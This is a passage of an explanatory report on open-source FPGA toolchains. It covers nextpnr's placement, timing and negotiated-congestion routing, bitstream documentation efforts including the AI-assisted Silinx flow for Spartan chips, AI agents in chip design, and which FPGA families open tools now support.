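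Trying moves one by one is slow on a design with tens of thousands of cells. By default, nextpnr's ECP5 version uses an analytical placer based on Gort and Anderson's HeAP algorithm, which calculates all the positions together. It treats connections as springs and minimises the sum of squared distances. Take two cells in a row at unknown columns a and b, between a fixed pin at column 0 and another at column 12. If each cell connects to its neighbours, the quantity to minimise is:

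a² + (b − a)² + (12 − b)²

At the minimum, 2a = b and 2b = a + 12, which gives a = 4 and b = 8. A real design gives thousands of such equations, but they are linear, so a computer solves them quickly. nextpnr solves for columns and rows separately. Squaring makes long connections count for more than they do in HPWL, so the placer weights each connection by the inverse of its current length and solves again, five times in each direction.

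This solution ignores the limit of one cell per position, so cells overlap. The placer spreads them out and then moves each one to a valid, free position nearby. It then adds a term to the equations that pulls each cell towards its last valid position, and repeats the cycle. According to its source code (Shah, 2019), the placer stops after five rounds in a row without improvement, or once the spring solution's total wire length exceeds 80 percent of the valid placement's. It keeps the best valid placement it found.

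A free position may still break the chip's rules, so the placer checks each proposed position against them. For example, the eight cells of an iCE40 tile share one clock signal, according to nextpnr's coding notes, so two cells with different clocks cannot go in the same tile. A and B use the same clock and enable signal, so they can share a tile.

### Refinement by simulated annealing

The placer finishes with simulated annealing, which improves a placement by trying small random changes. It moves a cell or swaps two, then recalculates the cost. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and keeps a change that raises it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the increase in cost and T is a number called the temperature, which falls as the program runs. A change that adds 2 to the cost has a 37 percent chance of being kept at T = 2, but less than a 2 percent chance at T = 0.5.

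Accepting bad moves early helps the program escape arrangements that no single swap can improve. This is less necessary after analytical placement, so nextpnr refines at a low temperature and accepts almost no bad moves. According to *The Road Less Traveled* (2026), VPR, the place-and-route program that most academic researchers use, uses annealing for placement, now assisted by reinforcement learning.

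### Timing analysis

Short total wire length does not guarantee a fast circuit. The clock can only tick as fast as the slowest path allows, where a path runs from one flip-flop to the next through whatever logic lies between them. In the counter, one path leads from `count[0]` through the XOR table to the flip-flop for `count[1]`. With invented delays, its time adds up like this:

| Part of the path | Nanoseconds |
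|---|---|
| Flip-flop output changes after the clock tick | 0.6 |
| Signal crosses the wires | 1.4 |
| Lookup table produces its result | 0.4 |
| Result must be stable before the next tick | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.5 |

A clock that ticks every 2.5 nanoseconds runs at 400 MHz. If the placer put A and B at opposite ends of the chip and the wires took 3.9 nanoseconds, the total delay would be 5 nanoseconds and the maximum clock speed would fall to 200 MHz.

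Timing analysis adds up these delays for every path. The slowest path is the critical path, and a path's slack is the time available to it minus its delay. nextpnr uses these figures to give each connection a criticality from 0 to 1, with connections on the critical path getting 1. Shah's placer multiplies the strength of each spring by 1 + 10 × criticality². A connection on the critical path pulls 11 times as hard as one with a criticality of 0, and a connection with a criticality of 0.5 pulls 3.5 times as hard.

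Before routing, nextpnr has not yet chosen the wires for a signal, so it estimates the delay from the positions of the two cells the signal connects. After routing, it can use the delays of the actual wires and switches. These delay figures come from the documentation projects, so an error in them can make a circuit fail at a clock speed that nextpnr reported as safe.

### Routing by negotiation

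To find a path of wires and switches for each connection, the router starts at the wire leaving the source cell and works outwards. At each step it extends the path with the lowest sum of its score so far and an estimate of what the rest of the path will add. This method is called A* search. Textbook versions use an estimate that is never too high, which guarantees the lowest-scoring path. nextpnr's *FAQ* calls for a slight overestimate, because the search is otherwise too slow.

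Routing is difficult because many signals compete for the same wires, and each wire can carry only one. The router that Shah and colleagues described in 2019 handled conflicts by repeatedly removing one signal's route and finding it another. nextpnr's manual page for the ECP5 version lists this older router, `router1`, as the default. The alternative, `router2`, uses negotiated congestion, a method that began with the PathFinder algorithm.

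Negotiated congestion lets signals share wires at first, and then raises the price of the shared ones until the signals separate. A common form of the cost of a wire n is:

c(n) = b(n) × h(n) × p(n)

- b(n) is the base cost, which usually reflects the wire's delay.
- h(n) is the history factor. It starts at 1 and rises after every round in which more than one signal used the wire.
- p(n) is the present congestion factor. It is 1 if no other signal is on the wire now, and higher if there are others. The router increases this penalty from round to round.

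Suppose `count[0]` and `count[1]` both need to reach cell C, and the best route for each uses the same wire, W, which has a base cost of 2. Each has only one other route, with a cost of 3 for `count[0]` and 6 for `count[1]`.

In round one the router ignores sharing, so both signals take W at a cost of 2. To resolve this conflict, the router raises the history factor of W to 1.5 and sets the present factor to 1.5 when one other signal is on the wire. In round two it reroutes `count[0]` first. Because `count[1]` is still on W, the cost of W is 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5, and `count[0]` moves to its other route, which has a cost of 3. The router then reroutes `count[1]`. No other signal is on W, so its cost is 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3. The other route for `count[1]` has a cost of 6, so `count[1]` stays on W.

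The order in which the router handles the two signals makes no difference in this example. If it routed `count[1]` first in round two, W would cost 4.5, still less than 6, and `count[0]` would move afterwards. A router that gave W to whichever signal came first might give it to `count[0]` and force `count[1]` onto its higher-cost route. The base costs would then add up to 8, compared with 5 after negotiation.

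The history factor keeps the router from moving signals back and forth between the same wires. With only the present factor, the router can move a group of signals off a crowded wire, crowd another one, and then move them back because the original wire is now empty. With the history factor, a wire that has caused repeated conflicts keeps a high penalty even when it is empty, so the router stops returning signals to it if they have a reasonable alternative.

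Other open routers use the same approach. *OpenPARF* (2023) applies it twice, first on a coarse grid and then on individual connections. *An Open-Source Fast Parallel Routing Approach for Commercial FPGAs* (2024) splits the chip into regions to route several nets at once, and adjusts the balance between present and past congestion to save time.

Chips also impose restrictions that a simple map of wires doesn't show. Besides the conflicts between switches that share bits, nextpnr's coding notes mention switch blocks whose power supply limits how many switches can be active. The router must be able to check such rules without separate code for every chip.

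### One engine for many chips

arachne-pnr, the earlier program for the iCE40, was not designed for several chip families. nextpnr's developers replaced it because they thought extending it would be harder than starting again. In the 2019 design, the general algorithms reach the chip only through a fixed set of functions. They can ask which positions exist, whether a cell may go in one of them, which switches lead out of a wire, and how long a signal will probably take between two points. For each chip family, a developer writes code that answers these questions, and compiles it with the general algorithms into a separate program such as `nextpnr-ice40`. The family's code also does the packing, and it can take over special jobs such as routing the clock.

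Describing a chip in code instead of a plain data file allows for irregular hardware and saves memory. Shah and colleagues reduced the full description of the largest ECP5 chip from 1 GB to 38 MB by storing repeated structures only once. The compressed description was only 13 percent larger than that of a chip with 25,000 logic elements, which is less than a third the size of the largest chip.

Adding support for a complete chip family is still a lot of work, so later frameworks supply more of the code. nextpnr's *Viaduct* provides ready-made data structures, and the developer adds only the chip's parts and special rules. It builds the whole map of wires in memory each time it starts, which suits chips of up to about 20,000 logic elements. For larger chips, developers use Himbächel. They write a Python script that describes each type of tile once, with its wires, logic elements and switches,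 then states which type sits at each position and which wires join up across tiles. A build step compresses this description into a database before anyone runs nextpnr. nextpnr's *Himbächel* puts the database's size at no more than about 100 MB even for chips with a million lookup tables, compared with several gigabytes uncompressed.

Such a script contains much the same information that a documentation project publishes: tile types, a grid, and the connections between tiles. Once outsiders have documented a new chip, they can convert their data, add packing rules and delays, and use the existing placer, router and timing analysis. An improvement to the router can benefit every supported family. Chips that differ from the usual pattern need more custom code, and a placer that works well on one family may need adjustment for another.

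### What the 2019 demonstration showed

Shah and colleagues reported working hardware from this flow on two FPGA families, the iCE40 and the ECP5. Their designs included a low-power neural-network accelerator and a complete computer system that could boot Linux, built around OpenRISC, an open processor design. Neither needed Lattice's software to produce the bitstream.

As an experiment, they also replaced nextpnr's usual search for a short route with a search for the longest one it could find, using a circuit that connects one input pin to one output pin. The change took 87 added lines of code. The chip, an iCE40 UltraPlus, has 125,000 wires and 1.3 million routing switches.

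| Search | Time limit | Measured delay (microseconds) | Share of reachable wires used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | about 0 s | 0.01 or less | 0.04% |
| Longest route | 10 s | 18.47 | 35.8% |
| Longest route | 300 s | 25.21 | 44.5% |
| Longest route | 3,000 s | 25.42 | 45.1% |

The delays are measurements from a physical chip. A signal took at least 2,500 times as long on the longest route as on the short one. Shah and colleagues suggested that such routes could help test a chip's wiring while the chip is in use. The experiment gives little evidence of how well nextpnr handles ordinary designs, but it shows how easily a user can replace a central part of the flow and still get a working bitstream.

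### The bitstream writer

After routing, nextpnr has a list of settings: the contents of each lookup table, the options of each flip-flop and the switches that are on. For cell B of the counter, the list includes the table value 0x0FF0, an active flip-flop, and the switches that bring in `count[0]` and `count[1]`. The bitstream writer looks up each setting in the bit database, sets the corresponding bits, and adds the commands and checksum that the chip requires. For the iCE40, icepack does the final conversion to binary, and ecppack does it for the ECP5.

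Writing the bitstream is the simplest step in the flow because it involves no design choices, but it matters most for independence from a vendor. Synthesis, placement and routing use published algorithms, so a programmer can write a new version of any of them. A weak placer produces a slower circuit, but without a bitstream writer the user cannot load the finished design onto the chip.

For example, nextpnr can place and route designs for NanoXplore's NG-Ultra through Himbächel, but according to its more recent installation instructions, creating the binary bitstream requires NanoXplore's own program, Impulse. Users of the open tools therefore still have to obtain Impulse and give it the complete design. Similarly, Xilinx's RapidWright project lets researchers change a design with their own algorithms, but the design then goes back into Vivado, Xilinx's own software.

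A tool can write working bitstreams before anyone understands the whole format. For example, in March 2019, nextpnr's instructions for one ECP5 board required the user to supply a base file of fixed and unknown bits, which the tools copied into every bitstream.

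## How does AI change the work of extending the open tools?

To support a new FPGA family, an open flow needs a bit database, a map of the chip's wires, delay figures, packing rules and a bitstream writer. Volunteers took months or years to produce these for the iCE40 and the Xilinx 7-series. By November 2026, Pedro Maló of NOVA University Lisbon had all of them for two discontinued Xilinx families, the Spartan-3E and the Spartan-6. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, wrote the code.

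*Silinx* (Maló, 2026) describes a browser-based toolchain built to keep old teaching boards in use. The boards depend on ISE 14.7, vendor software that does not run on macOS and is awkward to install on recent Windows and Linux. The replacement can also load the finished bitstream onto the board over USB. Yosys and nextpnr do most of the synthesis, placement and routing. Claude Code sessions wrote the rest of the software, along with the tests and documentation. Maló decided what to build, filed the issues, tried the results on real boards and reviewed the changes. Several sessions worked in parallel on separate issues, and one coordinated the merging.

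### Six switches in four runs

Maló documented the bitstreams by observing the vendor's program, as Project IceStorm and Project X-Ray had done. This is easier with ISE than with Vivado because ISE accepts designs written in the XDL text format. An experimenter can list exactly which switches a design should contain, and ISE turns the list into a bitstream without rearranging anything.

Testing one switch per design would still have taken hundreds of thousands of runs, so Maló tested many switches together, a technique called codeword batching. It starts with one routed design and makes several variants, each of which keeps some of the switches and drops the others. Every switch appears in its own combination of variants, and that combination is its codeword. With four runs, six switches can each appear in a different pair:

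| Switch | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a bit is 1 in the bitstreams from runs 2 and 4, and 0 in the other two. Switch E is the only switch that appears in runs 2 and 4 but not in the others, so the bit belongs to E. If a second bit follows the same pattern, it also belongs to E.

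Every switch appears in the same number of runs, which guards against mistaking a bit shared by two switches for one that belongs to a single switch. A bit is 1 in every run that includes any switch that sets it, so a bit that A and B share is 1 in runs 1, 2 and 3. No switch appears in three runs, so this pattern shows that the bit is shared. A and D or B and D would produce the same pattern, though, and distinguishing these cases requires further runs. If one switch appeared only in run 1 and another in runs 1 and 2, a bit they shared would look as if it belonged only to the second.

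Four runs instead of six is a small saving, but the saving grows quickly with the number of switches. There are 4,845 ways to choose four runs out of twenty, so Maló needed only 20 variants to measure all 4,072 switches of one course design. Each ISE run took about a minute, so the batch took roughly 20 minutes of computing, while testing one switch per run would have taken almost three days.

The Spartan-3E database took about 7,000 runs, or nearly five days of computing at that rate. The work began with a single design that stored a different number in the lookup tables of each of the 2,448 slices on one chip, the XC3S250E, so one bitstream showed where each slice's tables are stored. Because routing was batched, the routing switches and pins then took only about 185 runs. Memory blocks, multipliers and clock circuits took about 1,780, three other Spartan-3E chips about 2,250, and the remaining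 clock and pin settings about 2,000.

### Checking AI-written code against ISE

A wrong bit in the bitstream can make two outputs drive the same wire and cause a short circuit on a student's board. Maló therefore compares the new bitstream writer with the one in ISE. Once nextpnr has placed and routed a design, the flow saves the result as an XDL file. ISE converts this file, checks it against the chip's rules and writes a bitstream. The open flow writes another bitstream from the same file. The two must match byte for byte, and ISE's check must report no errors or warnings. The bitstreams matched for the course examples on all six supported chips, for test designs that exercise particular features, and for all the larger open-source designs that Maló checked.

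The comparison starts from a placed and routed design, so it can't catch earlier mistakes. If the flow put the wrong truth table into a lookup table, both programs would write the same wrong bits. To catch these errors, Maló also simulates the routed design and compares every flip-flop with nextpnr's netlist at each clock cycle. Bitstreams from the open flow also run on a physical Basys2, one of the Spartan-3E teaching boards.

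Such checks matter more when an AI agent writes the code, and Maló says a failing byte comparison "cannot be argued away". Between 6 October and 8 November 2026, the repository's main branch received 2,326 commits, about 70 a day, which is probably more than one person can review closely. The agents had to supply tests with every change, and a bug fix needed a test that fails on the old code. But the same agents wrote those tests, so they are a less independent check than a comparison with ISE, which nobody on the project wrote.

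The flow also avoids guessing at unknown bits. It removes every switch with unknown bits from nextpnr's map, so the router cannot use them. In the first version for the XC3S250E, this removed 28,030 of about 2.1 million switches, or 1.3 percent. If a design needs some other feature that Maló has not measured, the bitstream writer lists what is missing instead of writing a file. The adjustable delay on input pins was one such feature. In tests with random delay settings, only about 60 percent of the bitstreams matched ISE's, so the flow blocked the setting until Maló had measured each pin separately, which took 970 designs.

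### How the circuits compare with ISE's

Maló ran 67 open-source designs, including processors, encryption circuits and standard benchmarks, through both flows for the XC3S1200E, the largest Spartan-3E that the open flow covers. Both flows built 45 of them at every setting. ISE's synthesis program could not read 15, mostly because they use newer features of Verilog or VHDL (the other common hardware language). Seven more failed on their pin constraints. The open flow lets the user choose one of three goals, and the table compares each with the matching ISE setting. The percentages are geometric means over the designs that both flows built.

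| Goal | Slices used | Slowest path | Designs as fast as ISE's or faster | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 15% fewer | 14% shorter | 29 of 39 | 80% less |
| Speed | 21% fewer | 8% shorter | 28 of 40 | 11% less |
| Fast | 20% fewer | 12% longer | 10 of 39 | 84% less |

The open flow produces slower circuits at the Fast goal, which is meant for quick builds, because it makes only one placement and leaves long chains of logic as they are. One benchmark came out 57 lookup tables deep with a delay of 68.2 nanoseconds, while ISE reduced it to 17 levels and 25.7 nanoseconds. A later release gives such designs a second synthesis attempt, but the measurements do not include it. At the Speed goal, the open flow saves little build time because it tries up to 32 placements and keeps the fastest.

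A few extreme designs affect the averages. At the Area goal, a 128-bit adder takes 15.0 nanoseconds with the open flow and 113.3 with ISE, whose version passes through 127 lookup tables in a row. Without that design, the open flow's average advantage at this goal would fall from 14 percent to about 10. ISE, unchanged since 2013, is also a weak baseline by current standards. Maló has not yet compared Spartan-6 circuits with ISE's.

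These results depended on changes to how the flow uses Yosys and ABC. With Yosys's standard settings, one course design needed 886 lookup tables, compared with 309 for ISE. After the changes, it needed 278.

### The steps of October and November 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 October | First version of Silinx |
| 10 October | The flow uses its own placer and router |
| 18 October | Slowest paths 20% longer than ISE's, at normal effort |
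| 20 October | 3% longer |
| 25 October | 7% shorter |
| 29 October | nextpnr places and routes a first Spartan-3E design, a counter |
| 8 November | Final comparison, with nextpnr as the only placer and router |

Maló replaced a working home-made placer and router with nextpnr so that the Spartan chips could share an engine with many other chip families, even though this made the example circuits a few percent slower. The home-made version provided a standard for judging nextpnr's results, and nextpnr's Spartan code reused what had been learned from it about delays and packing.

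The dates show how quickly one person with coding agents could improve a placer and router against a fixed reference, but they don't measure the total effort. They cover only the time the code repository was public, and they leave out any preparation before 6 October and the hours Maló spent directing and reviewing. The project also started from Yosys, ABC and nextpnr, which other people had spent years writing, and from a bitstream outline that Xilinx had published.

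### Which parts carry over to larger chips?

Earlier in 2026, a hobbyist who posts as 14sea used Claude to work out the bitstream format of a chip from another maker, Altera's Cyclone IV. Claude wrote most of the code, and the first results took a weekend. The method was to compile one lookup table twice at the same position, first filled with zeros and then with ones, so that the two files differed only in that table's bits. The resulting program could write truth tables into a bitstream, and the logic worked on a real board. Routing was still incomplete, with only about 35 percent of the switches for one class of wires worked out.

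14sea concluded that one developer directing a language model can now do in days most of what used to take a community months. The weekend's results support this for logic, which is the smaller and easier part of a bitstream. Without the routing, a program can change the functions in an existing design but cannot wire up a new one.

Larger and newer chips are a harder test. UltraScale+ is a more recent Xilinx generation, now sold by AMD, and its largest chips go into data centres. Before coding agents were common, the *Bitfiltrator* project had located the bits for lookup tables, memory contents and register values in these chips. F4PGA's *Project U-Ray* aimed to document the whole format, but many entries in its list of target parts are still marked "TBD". No AI-assisted work on UltraScale+ bitstreams appears to be public, so there is no direct evidence of how well Maló's approach would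 work there.

The number of switches is probably not the main obstacle. The XC3S1200E has almost 7 million, but their bits repeat from tile to tile. Because of this repetition, Maló had to consider only 64,329 of the XC3S250E's 2.1 million switches, from one tile of each type. The number of possible codewords also grows quickly with the number of runs, from up to 184,756 equal-sized combinations with 20 runs to about 155 million with 30. Two switches that drive the same wire would conflict, so one design can't contain every switch, and a larger chip would need more batches.

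Limited control over the vendor's program is a bigger problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of hardware reverse engineering, finds that many methods depend on setting each element of a chip separately. ISE often allowed this, but Vivado does not, and the survey calls the problem unresolved, especially for routing. None of the UltraScale+ studies it compares recovered the routing. Maló's form of codeword batching needs this control because the experimenter chooses which switches appear in each variant.

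The survey recommends going back to correlation across many designs, as in Project X-Ray's fuzzers. The weakness of these fuzzers is switches that random designs never use or never separate from other switches. An AI agent could help by reading the list of unsolved switches, writing designs that force Vivado to use them, and repeating until the list is empty. This would save contributors' time but wouldn't reduce Vivado's running time. If each run took an hour instead of a minute, 7,000 runs would take 292 days on one computer, or about six days on fifty.

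Fixed blocks such as transceivers may need the most work. The Spartan chips that Maló documented have no high-speed transceivers, and even their clock circuits took hundreds of experiments. On the Spartan-6, the flow still does not cover every clock setting. A transceiver has many more settings, which depend on the speed and type of connection. Byte comparison would still work for each configuration that someone tried, but it could not show that every configuration had been tried. *SoK* warns that published claims of complete recovery often rest on tiny tests. One study reported 100 percent accuracy on an Artix-7, a 7-series chip, after testing a three-bit adder.

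Place and route seems to be less of a barrier. YosysHQ's *An open source FPGA toolchain for a European space-grade FPGA* (2024) reports on nextpnr support for NanoXplore's NG-Ultra, a large chip. In most benchmarks nextpnr performed about as well as NanoXplore's own program, though some designs came out much worse. According to YosysHQ's *Building alternative FPGA toolchains*, NanoXplore supplied the routing data as text, along with the bitstream tools, so nobody had to work out the format.

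Licence terms are a separate obstacle that coding agents do not remove. *SoK* notes that vendors' licences try to prohibit bitstream analysis. Maló relies on a right in EU law to observe and test a program that one lawfully uses. The project did not decompile any Xilinx program, read ISE's internal data files, or study its encryption or licence checks.

Someone less cautious could go to the program itself, since any software that writes bitstreams must contain the format in some form. Researchers reverse-engineered vendor software this way before AI agents existed, but agents make it much less work. An open-source project covered in InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) connects Claude Code and similar agents to the usual programs for reading compiled code. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) gives results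 from SRE-Bench, a test of this skill. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0 percent of the challenges on one attempt, compared with 55.9 percent for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If this works on design software, a vendor could no longer protect a format by limiting what its program lets users control, and would have to keep outsiders from getting the program at all.

### Agents that operate design tools

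Agents can also run existing design tools, including open ones for manufactured chips. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word list of requirements for a processor based on RISC-V, a free instruction set. Within 12 hours and without human help, the agent wrote the circuit description, tested and corrected it, and produced several layouts that met timing at 1.48 GHz. On the CoreMark benchmark, the processor scores about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011.

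According to the technology blog devtake, every step used open-source tools, including Yosys for synthesis and OpenROAD for layout. The process design kit was ASAP7, which academics created for research and which doesn't describe any real factory's process. Krishna and colleagues call the result ready for tapeout, but devtake considers it far from a chip that a manufacturer such as TSMC would produce.

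The processor was also a fairly easy task. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reports that the first version was weak at reasoning about architecture and understanding timing, and that it needed a very precise specification. It also reports that people in the industry objected that the underlying AI models may have seen open RISC-V processors in training. A less familiar design made with the newer version partly answers this objection. It is a circuit for a method that compresses the working memory of language models, and the run took about 80 hours.

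Open tools have no licence fees, so an agent can run as many copies as its computers can handle. It can also read and change the source code. Researchers are building on this with *CLOSER-Bench* (2026), which tests how well hardware agents carry a design through several stages on a limited budget, and *OpenLayout* (2026), an open platform for agents that do physical layout.

The large software companies are selling agents too, but these run the companies' existing programs. Downing (2026) observes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the new agents "all answer to older tools". Synopsys's Autopilot has seven specialised agents that can work alongside a customer's own (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Cadence bases its "virtual engineer" on its own design software and Nvidia's AI models (Evertiq, 2026,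 *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design*). Siemens has a similar product.

For GPT-Synopsys, a specialised chip design model, OpenAI is also paying for access to Synopsys's tools rather than trying to replace them. Synopsys (2026) announced the multi-year agreement to develop the model on 30 September 2026. Engineers will be able to give it a design goal, and its agents will run Synopsys's tools, interpret the results and revise the design until they have something for the engineers to review. In *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型*, 杨 (2026) reports for the Chinese news site DoNews that OpenAI will license the tools and the two companies will share revenue. OpenAI is relying on Synopsys's tools even though it has shown that its own models can improve real hardware. In November, it reported that they had optimised circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom AI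 chip.

FPGA engineers can become more dependent in the same way. FPGA Developer's *Using Claude Code to work with FPGAs* is by an engineer who now has Claude Code control AMD's tools through scripts and hardly ever opens their graphical interface. When asked to connect a high-speed Ethernet block to a socket on one of AMD's boards, the agent can set up the project in minutes using the example designs that come with Vivado. Open tools are weakest at fixed blocks like these, so an agent that makes the vendor's tools easy to use removes one reason to improve the open ones.

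Agents could also make it easier to leave a vendor. Kleinhans argues that so few companies dominate design software partly because engineers are reluctant to relearn their tools. That reluctance matters less if an agent writes the commands, but the open tool still has to produce a good enough circuit. However, a model trained mainly on one company's tools would probably work best with those tools, which would give customers a new reason to stay.

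Hosted models add another company that can see or refuse a request. If customers reach GPT-Synopsys through OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could block a user or a type of design, even if Synopsys's own programs run on the customer's computers. Maló depended on Anthropic in a similar way while Claude Code was writing Silinx. Once each piece of code was finished, it no longer depended on Anthropic. Anyone can now download the Spartan database and flow and run them in a browser without Claude or ISE.

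## Which FPGAs can be configured without vendor software, and what has been built on them?

At the end of 2026, open-source tools can produce bitstreams for several families of small and mid-sized FPGAs and, less reliably, for Xilinx's 7-series, but not for the large recent chips that data centres use.

The sizes in this table are approximate counts of lookup tables or the maker's nearest equivalent. They are only roughly comparable, because 7-series lookup tables have six inputs and those in the iCE40 and ECP5 have four.

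| Family (maker) | Documentation project | State of the open flow | Largest chip covered | Transceivers in the open flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCE40 (Lattice) | IceStorm | Stable | 7,680 (HX8K) | None on the chips |
| ECP5 (Lattice) | Trellis | Stable | 84,000 (LFE5-85) | Yes |
| Nexus (Lattice) | Oxide | Works, lightly tested | 39,000 (LIFCL-40) | Unconfirmed |
| LittleBee and GW-5 (Gowin) | Apicula | LittleBee stable, GW-5 recent | 138,000 (GW5AST-138) | Unconfirmed |
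| GateMate (Cologne Chip) | Peppercorn | The maker's own toolchain | 41,000 (CCGM1A2) | Yes |
| Cyclone V (Altera) | Mistral | Experimental | 114,000 (5CGTD9) | Unconfirmed |
| 7-series (Xilinx, now AMD) | X-Ray | Experimental | 299,000 (XC7K480T) | Goal of a 2023–2025 grant |
| NG-Ultra (NanoXplore) | Beyond | Place and route only | 537,000 (NG-Ultra) | Unconfirmed |
| UltraScale+ (AMD) | U-Ray | No complete flow | None | No |
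| Versal (AMD), Agilex and Stratix 10 (Altera) | None known | None | None | No |

"Unconfirmed" means some chips in the family have transceivers, but there is no clear public evidence that the open flow can use them. Maló's AI-written flow supports two discontinued families, the Spartan-3E and Spartan-6.

The experimental labels come from *devel/nextpnr* (Bodenmann, 2026), the March 2026 update that brought nextpnr 0.10 to the FreeBSD operating system. Its list of supported chips marks the 7-series, the Cyclone V and Lattice's older MachXO2 as experimental. The package's previous description left out the 7-series, GateMate and Gowin's GW-5. Nexus has no such label in the list, but nextpnr's installation instructions describe its support as experimental and mention tests only on engineering samples (chips made before full production).

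The selection of nextpnr versions that operating system maintainers distribute also suggests which are mature. FreeBSD's package includes only the iCE40, ECP5 and GateMate versions. Debian's *nextpnr 0.11.1+dfsg-1* (August 2026) also has versions for Gowin and Xilinx chips. Neither package supports Nexus or the Cyclone V. These packages have few users. In Debian's voluntary usage survey, 43 computers had nextpnr installed, though that figure excludes the many users who download ready-made bundles instead.

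A modest grant helped extend the coverage to Gowin's GW-5 series. NLnet, a Dutch foundation that distributes European Commission money to open-source projects, funded the work from April 2024 to April 2026. NLnet's *nextpnr for GW-5* describes the goal as documenting the chips and generating valid bitstreams for them. By March 2026, Bodenmann was listing the series without an experimental label.

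### Using the open flow on a small chip

Williams (2026), in *The FPGA Chronicles*, tried the open flow on the Tang Nano 20K, a hobby board with a Gowin chip. A free program called APIO installed Yosys and the other tools, and a three-line project file was enough to build a design for the board. Williams preferred the open tools for checking and simulating Verilog. Gowin's software depends on another company's simulator, which no longer seems to be accessible in the way Gowin expects.

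The vendor's software has other advantages, though. Gowin supplies ready-made blocks, from clock generators to whole processors, which Williams found hard to use with APIO. Gowin's tools also include a graphical editor for assigning pins, and they can add a logic analyser to a design to record signals inside the running chip. *Open-source FPGA Toolchains on ARM* (regymm, 2023) notes that the open tools for Xilinx chips lack a built-in logic analyser and Vivado's graphical method for assembling blocks, but considers them "more than enough for most use cases".

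A hobbyist can work around these gaps. A company with years of designs built from a vendor's blocks would have to find or write replacements before it could switch. Starting from scratch is easier, and at least one company has used the open flow for commercial equipment. Oxide, which sells complete server racks, has published the nextpnr log for the chip that controls the mainboard of its network switch. The design uses 15,068 flip-flops and 25,875 of the chip's 43,848 lookup tables, with a 50 MHz clock. The chip's size and the log's format match a mid-sized ECP5.

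In 2019, Shah and colleagues expected this kind of work to stay with certified vendor tools. A board controller has to be dependable, but it is a favourable case for open tools because at 50 MHz it does not need the last few percent of speed that a vendor's placer might add.

### Two vendors that cooperated

Cologne Chip, a small German FPGA maker, has no separate closed toolchain to protect. In *GateMate Toolchain*, the company tells customers to download OSS CAD Suite, a free bundle of open tools for Windows, macOS and Linux, including on a Raspberry Pi. Besides Yosys and nextpnr, the bundle contains gmpack, which writes the bitstream, and openFPGALoader, which loads it onto the chip.

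The tools contain code specific to GateMate chips. For example, nextpnr offers three ways of distributing a clock when a chip has more than one die (a separate piece of silicon in the same package). Cologne Chip, which could never spend the $200 million that Vivado cost Xilinx, gets a placer and router that other people maintain, but it gives up the control that a closed program would provide. If it stopped contributing to the tools, customers would still have a complete flow that they could copy and modify.

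NanoXplore, a French maker of radiation-resistant chips for space, also helped the open-source developers, but its customers still need the company's own program, Impulse, to write the bitstream.

The European Space Agency (ESA, 2024) reports that the developers ran the resulting bitstreams on a test board. The agency values a second toolchain because engineers can check the two against each other before a design goes into space.

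NanoXplore's arrangement is nearly as good as Cologne Chip's for a customer who wants a second opinion on a design, but it does not help a customer to whom NanoXplore refuses to supply Impulse.

### openXC7 and the larger Xilinx chips

The 7-series is the largest family for which anyone can write a bitstream without the vendor's software. The main project for it is openXC7, which combines Yosys, the Project X-Ray database and a version of nextpnr for Xilinx chips. openXC7 lists support for the Artix-7, Spartan-7, Zynq-7 and Kintex-7, including the Kintex-7 325T, 420T and 480T. AMD's free edition of Vivado has traditionally covered only the two smallest Kintex-7 chips, so openXC7 lets users of the larger ones avoid buying a licence.

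Two overlapping NLnet grants paid for much of the development. NLnet's *Kintex-nextpnr* describes the first, which ran from June 2022 to December 2023 and aimed at a complete flow for the Kintex-7. The second ran from June 2023 to April 2025. According to NLnet's *openXC7*, its main task was to support the fast transceivers on the Artix-7 and Kintex-7, which would make possible projects such as an open-source 10-gigabit Ethernet switch. These are the grant's aims and do not establish that the transceivers now work reliably.

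The European Commission provided the funding for security reasons. FPGAs are used in network switches, firewalls and mobile-phone base stations, and a malicious design program could insert a backdoor into any circuit it processes. Users can inspect an open program for such behaviour. The Commission was therefore paying to remove a dependence on American software, but it was concerned about tampering, whereas a government that wanted to restrict designs would care about whether the software could refuse to process them.

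The open flow also runs on computers that Vivado does not support. regymm built openXC7 on ARM computers and used it for an online compiling service. LiteX, a popular open framework for assembling computer systems on FPGAs, can use openXC7 instead of Vivado, according to a message in Libre-SOC's *FPGA bring up for platform definitions*.

The same exchange, from March 2024, records a serious failure. nextpnr could once route a design from Libre-SOC, a project to build an open processor, but after an update, routing "goes on forever". The openXC7 developers already knew of endless loops in nextpnr's newer router, `router2`. They responded by adding recent improvements to an older, stable version and developing both versions in parallel. If the router never finishes, the user gets no bitstream, and the user can't tell in advance which designs will trigger the fault. By August 2026 the Xilinx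 code had moved into the main nextpnr project and into Debian, which should spare the developers from maintaining two versions.

### How do the results compare with Vivado's?

The best measurements cover only synthesis, the first half of the flow. In *Narrowing the Synthesis Gap* (2023), Barzen, Reais-Parsi and colleagues tested Yosys with ABC9, the newer of its two methods for fitting logic into lookup tables. They synthesised each design once with Yosys and once with Vivado 2022.1, then had Vivado place and route both versions, so any difference in the result came from synthesis.

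A script found the highest clock speed by binary search. It gave Vivado a target clock period, shortened the period if Vivado met it, lengthened it if Vivado failed, and repeated this until it found the shortest period that worked. The tests used an Artix-7 and a newer chip, a Virtex UltraScale. The figures are averages relative to Vivado.

| Designs | Chip | Slowest path | Lookup tables used |
|---|---|---|---|
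| 22 standard academic benchmarks (VTR) | Artix-7 | Equal | 4.4% more |
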